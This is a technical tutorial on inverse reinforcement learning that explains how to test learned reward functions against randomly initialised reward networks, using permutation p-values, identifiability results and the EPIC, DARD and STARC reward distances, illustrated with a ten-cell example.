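# How to tell learned reward functions from random ones in inverse reinforcement learning

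## What is a learned reward function, and why compare it with a random one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to accumulate as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or transition. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with demonstrations of behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for them. This suits tasks that people can perform but would struggle to specify. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples.

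The inferred reward function is often a neural network, called a reward network, whose weights start at random values. The network computes a reward function even before training, because any set of weights yields a number for every state. This initial function is a random reward, and the function the network computes after training is a learned reward. Because of how IRL works, a learned reward can lack information about the demonstrator's goal, even if an agent trained alongside it behaves well.

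### Markov decision processes and a ten-cell example

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

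Expected return can also be written as the sum over states of occupancy times reward. The occupancy of a state is the sum, over all time steps t, of γᵗ times the probability that the policy is in that state at time t. The policy and the environment affect the return only through the occupancy, so the demonstrator's occupancy is enough to compute its return under any candidate reward without running the agent again.

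The running example is an environment of ten cells. The agent can move from any cell to any other or stay where it is, and the reward depends only on the cell it enters. The demonstrator goes to cell 7 and stays there, which counts as entering it at every step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted count of these entries is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the demonstrator's return is ten times the reward of cell 7.

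### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

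Here R is the vector of state rewards, P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, P_a is the matrix for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state for an agent that follows π, so the inequality means that departing from π for a single step never increases the expected return. The rewards that satisfy it make up the feasible set.

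The zero reward is always in that set, because when R = 0 the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for every policy. An agent that receives no reward has no reason to prefer one action to another, so every policy is optimal for it, including the demonstrated one. The same holds for any constant reward. Amin and Singh point out that further experiments cannot remove this degenerate solution, even if the observer can choose new environments and watch the agent in each. They add that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise an agent with zero reward would have to misclassify some agent with a real goal, because the zero-reward agent could behave in exactly the same way.

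In the ten-cell example, the feasible set contains every reward function that gives cell 7 at least as much reward as any other cell. One such function gives 1 to cell 7 and 0 to the rest. Another gives 1 to cell 7, 0.99 to cell 2 and −50 to the rest. The two would lead to quite different behaviour if someone closed cell 7, but they fit the demonstrations equally well. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a general difficulty of IRL. They explain that some differences between rewards never affect the optimal policy (a change of scale, or potential shaping, which adds the discounted change of some function of the state), while others do affect it, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited.

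### Maximum-entropy IRL

An IRL algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a probabilistic one. They model the demonstrator as someone who follows a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, better paths are exponentially more likely, and an occasional mistake does not rule a reward out. Among all distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average features, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preferences beyond those in the data. The algorithm then searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. (The 2008 method is only approximate where transitions are random. Later versions maximise causal entropy, which counts the randomness in the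 agent's choices and leaves out the randomness of the environment.)

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the earlier weighted sum of features with a neural network. Their algorithm initialises the network's weights and then updates them repeatedly. In each iteration, the network computes a reward for every state, a planning routine finds the policy that the maximum-entropy model predicts for that reward, and a second routine calculates how often this policy would visit each state. The algorithm then subtracts these expected visits from the demonstrator's actual visits and backpropagates the difference through the network as the error signal. This raises the reward in states the demonstrator visits more often than the model predicts and lowers it in states the demonstrator visits less often.

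This signal is weak or absent in states where both visit counts are close to zero. The rewards of those states come from the initial weights, weight decay, and the network's generalization from similar states.

The ten-cell example shows how much of the random start can survive training. Every cell is open from every other, so the agent has the same options wherever it goes, and the model's probability p(j) of entering cell j is exp r(j) divided by the sum of exp r(i) over all ten cells. The zero reward is no longer a solution, because it gives the demonstrator's move a probability of only one in ten. Suppose the reward is a table of ten numbers with random starting values. Each training step raises r(7) in proportion to 1 − p(7) and lowers every other r(j) in proportion to p(j). Eventually r(7) becomes the largest value. The higher of the other nine values fall faster, but if the steps are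 small, the order of those nine doesn't change. The demonstrator therefore determines only that cell 7 ranks first, and the rest of the ranking comes from the random initialisation.

On real data, a baseline also helps measure how much the learning contributed. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the most likely route under the learned reward shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that predicted the fastest route, with no reward learned from the drivers, reached 72.38%. They report the improvement as statistically significant, but only the difference of about six percentage points should be credited to the demonstrations.

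### Adversarial IRL

Solving the whole planning problem at every update is expensive, and it requires a model of the environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both with a method known as AIRL. It trains two things in alternation: a policy, and a discriminator, which is a classifier that estimates whether a transition came from the demonstrator or from the policy. The discriminator has a fixed form:

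D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward term. The function h is the shaping term, which absorbs potential shaping that would otherwise end up in g. To recover a reward, Fu and colleagues recommend a variant in which g depends only on the state.

In each round of training, the current policy produces trajectories in the environment. Logistic regression then adjusts g and h so that D is high on the demonstrator's transitions and low on the policy's. The algorithm sets the policy's reward to log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), and improves the policy on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning method. As the policy comes to resemble the demonstrator, their transitions become harder to tell apart. Ideally, the two end up identical and D equals ½ everywhere. By the formula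 for D, exp f then equals the demonstrator's action probability, so f is the advantage function, which measures how much better each action is than average in that state. If transitions are deterministic and suitably connected, and the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant.

Which of these functions a researcher treats as "the reward" can affect how well it works when the environment's dynamics change. Fu and colleagues tested this on randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and four actions, in which the true reward was 1 for acting in state 0. The version that learned a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while a version whose reward also depended on the action recovered a shaped advantage function. The researchers then changed the transition probabilities and computed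 the best policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only marginally better than acting at random.

### Good imitation beside an uninformative reward

The clearest case of good behaviour without a good reward is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method by Ho and Ermon. It uses a similar alternation but has no special structure in its discriminator. On a simulated four-legged robot, Fu and colleagues measured an average score of 1358.7 for GAIL's policy, against 1537.9 for the expert and −108.1 for a random policy. They also note that GAIL's discriminator, at its optimum, outputs 0.5 for every state and action. This constant is as uninformative as a zero reward, so everything the system has learned about the task is then in the policy.

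In practice, training stops before the ideal end point, so the discriminator won't be perfectly flat, but we can't tell from the policy's score alone how much information the discriminator still holds. AIRL's structure helps because f keeps its content even when D is ½ everywhere. But AIRL still alternates between reward and policy updates, and each round only slightly changes a policy already shaped by earlier rounds. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found that rewards from such methods often fail to train a strong new agent from scratch, even in the original environment, so a test of a learned reward has to examine the reward itself.

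### The comparison as a statistical test

A well-known neuroscience study shows why analyses need a proper baseline. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for multiple comparisons, found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of error in studies of neural networks. In its demonstration, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. The paper proposes running the same analysis on the same architecture with randomised weights, and using a hypothesis test to compare the results with those from the trained network.

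For a reward network the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a statistic, meaning a single number computed from a reward function, with higher values for rewards that look more informative. Make this choice before looking at the results.
2. Compute the statistic on the learned reward.
3. Draw N fresh sets of weights for the same architecture from the same initialisation scheme (the distribution that supplied the starting weights), and compute the statistic on each in exactly the same way. The spread of these values is the null distribution.
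4. Count the number k of random rewards that score at least as high as the learned one. The p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + N).

The test is wrong without the added ones. If training had achieved nothing, the learned reward would be one more draw from the same distribution, and each of the N + 1 possible ranks would be equally likely. The chance of a rank as good as the observed one would then be (1 + k)/(1 + N). *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives a formula for the false-positive rate when k/N is used instead, which comes to 2/21, or about 9.5%, with 20 random draws and a nominal 5% threshold. Using k/N can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. Under the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + N), so 99 random rewards allow 0.01 at best, and 999 allow 0.001. A researcher who tries many statistics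 on one network also needs to correct for multiple comparisons, as with the salmon.

In the ten-cell example, the p-value depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Suppose the statistic is cell 7's rank among the ten rewards, and the untrained network is equally likely to give any cell the highest reward. Cell 7 then ranks first in about one in ten random reward functions, so with N = 999, k is about 100 and the p-value is about 0.10, even if the learned reward is perfect. A more sensitive statistic is the gap between cell 7's reward and the highest reward among the other cells, divided by the standard deviation of all ten rewards. A learned reward of 1 for cell 7 and 0 elsewhere scores 3.33, the highest possible value. Random rewards almost never come close to that, so the p-value drops to 0.001.

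A small p-value shows only that the learned reward is unlike a draw from the initialisation scheme. For example, if the discriminator had collapsed to a constant and the statistic measured flatness, no random network would be as flat. The p-value would be as small as N allows, but the reward would still be worthless. The meaning of a rejection therefore depends on whether the statistic is related to the demonstrator's goal.

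What the comparison shows also depends on the choice of null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives to full randomisation, including re-initialising a single block of the network and using partly trained checkpoints, and each tests something different. Comparing the learned reward with a freshly initialised network tests whether training changed the reward in the respect that the statistic measures. It cannot separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of training in general. The natural comparison for that is a network trained in the same way on demonstrations of some other behaviour.

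## Which differences between two reward functions leave behaviour unchanged?

Two reward functions can disagree about almost every transition and still rank all policies in the same order. A correct reward can therefore look random if a researcher computes a statistic on the raw numbers. Before comparing a learned reward with random ones, researchers should remove the differences that don't affect behaviour, using the same method for every reward.

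### Changes that preserve the ranking of policies

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number c > 0. This multiplies every policy's return by c, so the better of two policies stays the better one. A constant shift adds the same number c to every reward, which adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. (This holds for tasks that run forever. If an agent can end an episode early, a positive shift favours long episodes and a negative shift favours short ones.)

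Potential shaping takes any function Φ of the state, the potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel in pairs over a whole path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts the same amount after discounting, and this continues until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy does not affect the starting state s₀, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

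Redistribution over next states changes the rewards of individual outcomes but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state. Suppose an action leads to cell 2 or cell 3 with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same expectation as 2 for one and 0 for the other. In a deterministic environment each action has one outcome, so redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible transitions, but by any amount. A reward network that takes (s, a, s′) as input also outputs rewards for impossible transitions, and no training data corrects them.

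*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one into the other. This is stricter than requiring the same optimal policy. In the ten-cell example, the reward that singles out cell 7 and the one that also gives 0.99 to cell 2 share an optimal policy but rank the other policies differently, so a good comparison should distinguish them.

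No number of demonstrations in a single environment can rule out shaping, constant shifts or redistribution. Whether they can rule out scaling depends on the model of the demonstrator. A perfectly optimal demonstrator behaves the same at any scale, but a maximum-entropy demonstrator makes fewer mistakes as the rewards grow, so how often it makes them reveals the scale. This works only if the researcher knows how much weight the demonstrator gives to randomness. Otherwise the data determine only the ratio of the reward to that weight.

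A change of environment can reveal redistribution, because the expected reward of an action changes with the transition probabilities. Shaping in the form above, however, preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities and any starting distribution, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

### A correct reward that looks like noise

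Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a maximum-entropy demonstrator. Their demonstrator maximises expected reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, and takes every action with some positive probability π(a | s). The rewards that produce this policy are

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

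where T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states s′, and V can be any function of the state. Each V yields exactly one such reward, and V is then the demonstrator's value function under it.

Substituting the reward into the demonstrator's choice rule shows that V has no effect on behaviour. The demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of (R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′))/λ. The last term of the reward cancels the future value, leaving π(a | s) times a factor that is the same for every action in that state. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk free numbers and the policy fixes n(k − 1) of them, which leaves n undetermined. In the ten-cell environment, where each action is a choice of which of the ten cells to enter, the demonstrations fix 90 of the 100 numbers.

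Suppose that λ = 1 and the demonstrator enters cell 7 with probability 0.91 and each other cell with probability 0.01, wherever it starts. Let the reward now depend on the cell the agent leaves as well as the one it enters. The reward for moving from cell i to cell j is then log p(j) + V(i) − 0.9V(j), where p(j) is the probability of entering cell j. If V is zero everywhere, the reward is −0.09 for entering cell 7 and −4.61 for entering any other cell, so it is easy to see that cell 7 is the goal.

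Now let V consist of ten random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, among them V(7) = 120, V(4) = 30 and V(2) = −80. For an agent in cell 4, two of the ten options look like this:

| Move from cell 4 | Immediate reward | Discounted value of the next cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| to cell 7 | −78.094 | 108 | 29.906 |
| to cell 2 | 97.395 | −72 | 25.395 |

The immediate reward for entering cell 2 is about 175 higher than for entering cell 7. But the sums differ by 4.511 in favour of cell 7, and the exponential of 4.511 is 91, so the agent enters cell 7 91 times as often as cell 2. The policy is the same as before, although the part of the reward that encodes the goal now accounts for only about one ten-thousandth of its variance. A plot of the 100 rewards would look like random stripes, and most tests on the raw numbers would classify the reward as untrained.

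Ten numbers generate all of the noise, so a researcher who knows its form can remove it. A table of 100 independent random rewards has no such pattern.

This can't make up for missing data, such as the missing information about the other nine cells when the demonstrator always enters cell 7. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer sees every action in every state often enough to estimate its probability.

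### What AIRL recovered, and how it transferred

The same formula explains why AIRL's state-action reward failed to transfer in the experiment with 16 states and four actions. At the ideal end of training, that reward is log π(a | s), which is the formula with λ = 1 and V = 0. It is correct in the training environment, but it rewards the demonstrator's actions rather than reaching the goal. When Fu and colleagues changed the transition probabilities, those actions led to other states, whereas the state-only reward still favoured state 0. For their plots, they also shifted the rewards to a common mean, which removed the one remaining ambiguity, an additive constant.

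They found the same contrast in two larger tasks. In a maze, a point mass had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the old path, which the wall now blocked. In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward averaged 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. A policy copied over from GAIL scored −58.8.

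The state-only reward therefore contained information about the goal, though it yielded less than half the true reward's score. The comparison did not include a policy trained on the output of an untrained network, and the failed methods, which scored between −43 and −59, are only a rough substitute for that baseline.

### When demonstrations identify the reward

Observing two demonstrators can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives a version of the formula with its own V, and setting the two versions equal produces a system of linear equations. If the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

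In the ten-cell example, two discount factors are enough to tell the noisy reward from the simple one. A second agent with γ = 0 responds only to the immediate reward. From cell 4, it would strongly prefer cell 2 to cell 7 under the noisy reward, but would still prefer cell 7 under the simple reward. In practice, the linear equations also have to be well conditioned, because otherwise small errors in the estimated policies could cause large errors in the recovered reward.

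A time limit can serve the same purpose. Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that observing a single agent can identify a reward in a deterministic environment if the task has a fixed length and the reward doesn't change over time. Cao and colleagues extended this to random transitions and to a known final reward. If the agent takes two steps in the ten-cell environment, its second choice depends only on immediate rewards, so it reveals the rewards within each cell up to one unknown number per cell. Its first choice also depends on the value of making the second choice from each cell, so it reveals those ten numbers up to a single constant. This method requires many episodes and a separate estimate of the policy at each step.

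The third route is to restrict the form of the reward, as AIRL does when it allows only the current state as input. This works in the ten-cell example. A state-only reward fits the demonstrator with probabilities 0.91 and 0.01 only if cell 7's reward is log(91)/0.9, or about 5.01, higher than every other cell's, which determines the reward up to a constant added to every cell.

In some ordinary environments, a learned reward can contain a checkerboard pattern of any strength without affecting behaviour. Suppose an agent on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square at every step, so that it alternates between black and white. We add c to the reward of every black square and subtract c/γ from every white one. If the agent starts on black, each bonus cancels the discounted penalty that follows it, so the total change is zero. If it starts on white, the total change is −c/γ whatever route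 it takes. If the agent could also stay where it is, the pattern could change its behaviour.

Fu and colleagues excluded such cases with a decomposability condition. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from a common state in one step, and the condition requires a chain of links between every pair of states. Cao and colleagues point out that this is not sufficient, because the condition holds when the agent has only one action but random transitions connect all the states, and watching that agent reveals nothing about its reward. The condition is both necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state offers as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

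Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) propose a different condition in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant when the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy and I is the identity matrix. Since P is usually unknown, they treat each of its rows as a random draw from a flat distribution over all possible rows. They then use random matrix theory to show that, in large environments, P − I has one singular value equal to zero and all the others close to 1, so the rank condition almost always holds. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this result. They conclude that AIRL's poor transfer in practice comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it rather than from the framework.

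Even if the rank calculation is right, the condition does not guarantee that the reward is identifiable. Suppose an environment has two actions with identical effects. The demonstrator then chooses between them at random whatever its reward, so every state-only reward fits, even though P − I can easily have the required rank. If the two actions later come to have different effects, those rewards lead to different behaviour. The condition is insufficient because the proof averages the transition probabilities over the demonstrator's actions, whereas Cao and colleagues show that identification depends on the differences between actions. Assuming a flat distribution is also optimistic, because it lets the agent jump from almost any state to any other. When Zhang and colleagues added walls to the simulated environment, some singular values moved further from 1 as the walls became wider. Their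 explanation for AIRL's failures therefore has to rest on their experiments with different algorithms.

### The EPIC distance

When a network's inputs allow shaping, a researcher can remove the shaping after training. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) removes it and then measures the distance between two rewards, without training a policy.

1. Choose a distribution over states, a distribution over actions, and a coverage distribution over transitions.
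2. Canonicalise both rewards, which means mapping all rewards that differ only by shaping to one standard representative. The formula is

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

   where S and S′ are independent draws from the distribution over states and A is a draw from the distribution over actions.
3. Draw transitions from the coverage distribution and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. This measure of linear association runs from −1 to 1 and ignores positive scaling and constant shifts.
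4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and write m for the average potential, the three terms in step 2's expectation change by γ(γm − Φ(s′)), −(γm − Φ(s)) and −γ(γm − m). These changes sum to Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which cancels the shaping we added.

With uniform distributions, the formula removes V completely from the noisy ten-cell reward and leaves 4.06 for entering cell 7 and −0.45 for entering any other cell. It changes the simple reward of 1 and 0 to 0.9 and −0.1. The first result is 4.51 times the second, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. Without step 2, the correlation between the two rewards would be about −0.26 and the distance 0.79.

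Rewards that differ only in shaping and scale have distance 0, and exactly opposite rewards have distance 1. Unrelated rewards have ρ = 0, which gives a distance of √½, or about 0.71. Random rewards cluster around that value rather than near 1, so a distance of 0.7 does not indicate partial success.

The width of the cluster depends on the environment. If each of the ten cells has an independent, normally distributed reward, the correlation with the simple reward has a standard deviation of one third, so about two thirds of random rewards have distances between 0.58 and 0.82. Roughly one in five is within 0.6 of the simple reward by chance. In an environment with thousands of independent rewards, a distance of 0.6 would be strong evidence of learning. But a neural network's outputs are correlated, so the spread has to be measured on actual random networks rather than calculated from the number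 of states.

Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between AIRL rewards and the true reward in a version of the maze task, using transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. The state-only reward had distances from 0.40 to 0.57, clearly below the 0.71 expected for an unrelated reward. The state-action reward was further from the truth than an unrelated reward would be, with distances from 0.78 to 0.93, which correspond to correlations between −0.20 and −0.73. A one-sided test for rewards closer to the truth than random ones would miss this. A two-sided test could detect that training had changed the reward, although the change was not an improvement.

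A small distance also limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that optimal policies make. With uniform coverage, K can reach the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 1,000 for the ten cells. The limit would then be 160,000‖R‖ times the distance, which is useful only for distances very close to zero.

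### DARD: avoiding impossible transitions

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates the reward on transitions that may never occur, such as a robot teleporting across a room. This is deliberate, since a transition that is impossible now might become possible in a new environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) argues that including these transitions makes EPIC unreliable for learned rewards, whose values on them are arbitrary.

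Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a possible successor of s, and S″ is a possible successor of s′. The last term pairs S′ with S″. A transition between them may be impossible, but the two states are usually close together. Pairing them makes the average potentials cancel however the successors are distributed.

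Wulfe and colleagues trained a network by regression on a shaped version of the true reward for a task in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies trained on the network's reward scored 12.0 on average, compared with 9.6 for policies trained on the true reward, so the network had clearly learned the task. But with transitions from a random policy, EPIC gave a distance of 0.69 between the network's reward and the true one, almost the value for an unrelated reward, while DARD gave 0.03. As a check, they built a reward that equalled the shaped one on possible transitions and was noise on impossible ones. EPIC gave 0.64 for this reward and DARD gave 0.

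When used to tell learned rewards from random ones, EPIC can therefore miss successful training altogether. DARD has the opposite limitation, because it assumes that transition probabilities will stay roughly the same and can overlook errors on transitions that only a new environment would allow.

### STARC: removing redistribution as well

EPIC and DARD remove shaping and scaling but not redistribution. Skalse and colleagues require a canonicalisation that removes both shaping and redistribution, and they remove scaling in a separate step afterwards. They call the resulting family of distances STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). One of their constructions uses an arbitrary fixed policy π and its value function V^π under the reward in question:

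C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

The expectation is over the possible next states S′, so rewards that differ only by redistribution give the same result. The expression is the advantage of action a over the average action of π. The method then divides each canonical reward by its size to remove scaling, and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward instead of the other. They also report that, in their experiments, it tracked this loss more closely than EPIC or DARD.

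At the ideal end point of training, AIRL's state-action reward is log π(a | s), which is the true reward changed only by shaping and redistribution. A STARC distance computed with the training environment's transition probabilities is therefore zero, even though EPIC can give a large distance and the reward fails when the dynamics change. An evaluation should state whether it tests that the reward is right for the training environment, as STARC does, or that it would stay right in others, as EPIC does.

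As with EPIC, the scale needs care. If both the size and the distance use ordinary Euclidean length, opposite rewards are 2 apart and uncorrelated ones about 1.41. A constant reward becomes zero after canonicalisation, and Skalse and colleagues leave it at zero instead of dividing by its size. Its distance from every informative reward is therefore 1, so a network that has collapsed to a constant output appears closer to the true reward than an uncorrelated network does. With EPIC, the correlation of a constant reward is undefined. A researcher should check for a constant reward before interpreting either distance.

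### Does the answer depend on the chosen transitions?

An obvious objection is that the result of canonicalisation depends on distributions that the researcher picks. For pure shaping it makes no difference, because the EPIC formula cancels any potential exactly under any choice. For all other differences the choice does matter. Gleave and colleagues calculate how much an error in the reward of a single transition, from x to x′ by action u, affects the correction that canonicalisation applies to the rest. The largest change is the size of the error times

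(1 + γD(x)) · D(u) · D(x′)

where D gives the probability of each state or action under the chosen distributions. With uniform distributions over ten cells and ten actions, this is about 1% of the error. If the distributions follow the demonstrator, who enters cell 7 91% of the time, an error in the reward for staying in cell 7 changes the correction by 1.5 times its own size. Broad distributions are therefore safer, though very broad ones include more of the impossible transitions that cause trouble for EPIC.

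EPIC distance can miss any error in states that the coverage distribution leaves out. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 with transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 with transitions from an expert policy, because both policies rarely or never visited that state. A mixture of the two policies reached it more often and gave a distance of 0.40. For the learned rewards, the distances varied by less than a factor of two across coverage distributions, and their ranking stayed the same. This problem is therefore serious for rewards with rare but large errors, and milder for the learned rewards in that experiment.

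Sparse data cause a further problem because the averages must come from the transitions in the dataset. EPIC cancels shaping only if the average potential of the next states is the same in every term. If a researcher averages only over recorded successors, the average differs from state to state and part of the shaping remains. In the noisy ten-cell example, with five recorded successors per cell chosen at random, the leftover noise would have a standard deviation of around 40, compared with a signal of 4.5. When the reward is a network, the researcher can fill the gaps by evaluating it on unrecorded transitions, but this brings back the arbitrary outputs that DARD tries to avoid.

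None of this invalidates the p-value if the researcher chooses the distributions without looking at the learned reward and uses the same ones for every random reward. A poor choice only reduces the chance of detecting real learning, or makes the test focus on transitions that don't matter. The p-value is invalid, however, if the transitions come from the policy trained alongside the learned reward, because that policy tends to visit states where the learned reward is high, which gives the learned reward an advantage over the random ones.

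## What does an untrained reward network compute, and how much does the initialisation scheme matter?

The null distribution comes from untrained networks, so its width depends on what they compute. An untrained network tends to give similar rewards to similar states, rather than an independent random reward to each. The initialisation scheme determines whether those rewards vary widely from state to state or hardly at all.

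### The common schemes

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a bias and applies an activation function. The usual activation function in hidden layers is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most schemes draw every weight independently from a distribution with mean zero, and they differ mainly in its variance. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the variances are:

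| Scheme | Variance of each weight | If both numbers equal n |
|---|---|---|
| He | 2/n_in | 2/n |
| Xavier | 2/(n_in + n_out) | 1/n |
| PyTorch default | 1/(3n_in) | 1/(3n) |

Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed the Xavier scheme in 2010 as a compromise between preserving the size of the signal going forwards through the network and that of the error signal going back. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues chose a larger variance to make up for ReLU, which removes half of the signal on average. By default, PyTorch draws each weight of an ordinary layer uniformly between −1/√n_in and 1/√n_in. (A uniform distribution between −s and s has variance s²/3, hence the 3 in the table.) PyTorch draws the biases from the same range, whereas users of the other two schemes usually start them at zero.

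Orthogonal initialisation chooses a layer's weights jointly, so that the rows of the weight matrix are perpendicular and have equal length. If that length is 1, an n × n matrix has a mean squared weight of 1/n, as in the Xavier scheme, and preserves the length of every input vector exactly. Independent weights with the same variance preserve it only on average. Multiplying the orthogonal matrix by √2 raises the mean squared weight to 2/n, as in the He scheme.

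Zero initialisation sets every weight and bias to zero. The network then computes the zero reward, which is always in the feasible set, and gradient descent can't turn it into anything more useful. The gradient for an output weight is proportional to the activity of a hidden unit, which is zero. The gradient for any earlier weight passes through the output weights, which are also zero. Only the output bias can change, and it adds the same constant to every state's reward. In maximum-entropy IRL even the bias stays at zero, because the demonstrator's and the model's state visits have the same total, so the error signals sum to zero.

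### How the signal shrinks from layer to layer

In a layer with n inputs and no biases, each unit computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ before applying the activation function. The weights are independent with mean zero and variance v, so the cross terms in z² average to zero and the mean of z² is v(x₁² + … + xₙ²), which is nv times the mean square of the inputs.

If the inputs come from ReLU units, their mean square is half that of the previous layer's z, because z is equally likely to be positive or negative and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each layer fed by ReLU units therefore multiplies the mean square of z by nv/2. This factor is 1 for the He scheme, 1/2 for Xavier and 1/6 for the PyTorch default.

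Suppose that the ten-cell environment describes each cell to the network by 64 numbers with a mean square of 1. The network has three layers of weights, leading to two hidden layers of 64 units and a single output, the reward. The mean square of z then develops as follows:

| Scheme | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Typical size of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
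| Xavier | 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| PyTorch default | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.0093 | 0.10 |

The halving doesn't apply to the first layer, because that layer receives raw inputs. Under Xavier initialisation, the output layer barely shrinks the signal because it has 64 inputs and only one output, which raises the variance of its weights to 2/65.

Under the PyTorch default, all ten rewards lie within a few tenths of zero. The default biases raise the typical size from 0.10 to 0.12, mostly by adding the same offset to every cell. Each additional hidden layer divides the signal from the state by √6, or about 2.4, while each new set of biases is added at full size. The output of a deep default network is therefore nearly the same for every state.

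### Schemes differ more in scale than in shape

Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number multiplies every reward by that number. If He, Xavier and PyTorch-default initialisation all draw weights from the same family of distributions, such as uniform distributions, the resulting networks compute the same random functions at different scales. EPIC and STARC distances ignore scale, so their null distributions for these networks are identical under all three schemes.

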